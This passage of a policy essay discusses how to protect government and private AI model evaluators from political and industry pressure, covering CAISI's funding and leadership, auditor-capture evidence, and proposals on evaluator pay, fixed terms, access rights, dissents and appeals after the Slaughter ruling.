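The government's own evaluators had little protection even before the *Slaughter* ruling. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that CAISI's new director lost the job in April, within days of taking it. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has also served as acting director since then.

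CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. (Sexton's August memo put the figure at $15 million.) If it had to review 40 models a year, $10 million would allow $250,000 for each, with nothing left for research or standards. The tests are also becoming more demanding. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, said that earlier methods checked only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. Evaluators now need to examine every step the agent took, because it may have made a serious mistake on the way to a correct result.

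The unit has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. Outsiders can't judge evaluators without seeing their findings. Publishing the reports would also help the evaluators build a track record that might persuade an official to trust them.

Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the industry. The AP's report gives no example of this, and some people argue that being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more attention and money. They may be right, but CAISI's influence would then depend on the goodwill of the people it might have to contradict.

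Trump's Super Intelligence Force reports directly to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Hindustan Times. Besides Clayton, its leaders are the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the head of the federal personnel office and the chairman of the FTC, the agency at the centre of the *Slaughter* case. None of those jobs involves testing AI models. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and the Pentagon official showed that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy. Some secrecy is reasonable when a finding could help an attacker, but secrecy also makes political interference harder to detect.

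FRONTIER would do little to protect the government's evaluators from this kind of pressure. It bypasses CAISI and gives most of the work to the new Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint without a Senate vote. The bill authorises no annual funding for the office, while the earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for three years.

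### Evaluators who depend on developers

Private evaluators are less exposed to pressure from the White House, but they depend on developers for access and sometimes for pay. An evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer knows that the developer can hire someone else next year, so the developer can influence it without making threats. Evaluators may then start putting the industry's interests ahead of the public's, which economists call capture.

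An experiment in India suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid affects their honesty. Factories in Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors routinely reported levels just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

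The experiment introduced these changes together, so it doesn't show how much each one mattered. It also relied on measurements that someone else could repeat. An AI regulator could check in the same way whether a safeguard stops a known attack, but it couldn't re-measure the chance of a rare disaster.

#### Pay, assignment and terms

A regulator could charge every large developer a fee based on its size and pay evaluators from the pool, whatever they found. Congress did something similar in 2002, when it created a board to oversee the auditors of American public companies and funded it with a fee on those companies. An evaluator whose pay didn't depend on her results would risk less by reporting bad news, but she would still have a reason to please a developer that could choose her replacement.

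The regulator could therefore assign evaluators itself, so that developers couldn't shop for a lenient one. After *Slaughter*, though, the President will probably control any federal regulator that does this, and evaluators could end up depending on the White House instead of developers. Choosing evaluators by lottery from a list of qualified firms would weaken both the President's influence and the developers'. But few firms have the necessary skills and security clearances, and a lottery might assign a specialist in cyberattacks to judge a biological risk.

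A fixed term would stop a developer from dropping an evaluator after an unwelcome report. The term should probably not be renewable, since an evaluator hoping for a second has a reason to be lenient near the end of the first. A limit also stops evaluators from becoming too comfortable with a company. American rules already require the lead partner on a public company's audit to step aside after five years. A fixed term now protects a private evaluator better than a commissioner, because a President can cut a commissioner's term short, as Sotomayor points out in the Supreme Court case.

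None of these measures guarantees access. An evaluator with secure pay and a four-year contract can still miss a danger if the developer hides it, so she also needs a legal right of access to models, documents and staff. FRONTIER's daily fines for withholding access would help, but an evaluator can't complain that something was withheld unless she knows it exists.

#### Dissents and appeals

The law could let an evaluator publish her reasons when an official rejects or softens her finding. This would take few resources and would warn the public even if she couldn't stop the release. She might have to leave out details that would help an attacker, but the official who overruled her shouldn't decide which details those are, because he could remove the evidence that made her objection convincing.

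Appeals would give developers some protection against a careless or biased evaluator. But if only developers can appeal, an evaluator can avoid losing appeals by clearing doubtful models. A fairer system would also let someone challenge a decision to clear a model or ignore a referral. Appeals take time, so a legislature would have to decide whether a model could launch while an appeal is pending.

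### Independence and accountability

Every protection against improper pressure also makes a bad evaluator harder to remove. If a commissioner with a seven-year term was far too cautious, patients could wait years for useful models, and no election would change that. The majority in the Supreme Court case argues that when officials use power badly, people should know whom to blame and whom to fire. It adds that an agency independent of the President is still subject to politics, because it often becomes more subservient to Congress.

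Sotomayor answers that independence stops a President from using agencies to punish enemies and reward allies. Even Gorsuch, who joined the majority, worries that a President could use several agencies at once against a company that is out of favour. He writes that electoral accountability is good but "cannot be the only thing". An AI developer could face this danger because it might need export licences, government contracts and permission to launch from the same administration.

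Elections are a weak check on a single release, because people choose a President for many reasons and may never learn what evaluators found. Protecting the findings from suppression can therefore strengthen accountability. If a President can dismiss the official who makes the decision but can't suppress the evaluators' report, he has to defend the decision against evidence that voters have seen. Protecting the official from dismissal is harder to justify, since an official with a secure job and a veto answers to fewer people. After *Slaughter*, Congress probably can't create such an official.

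Even if the findings are published, a President who doesn't have to face another election can accept that the evaluators are right and still let the launch go ahead.
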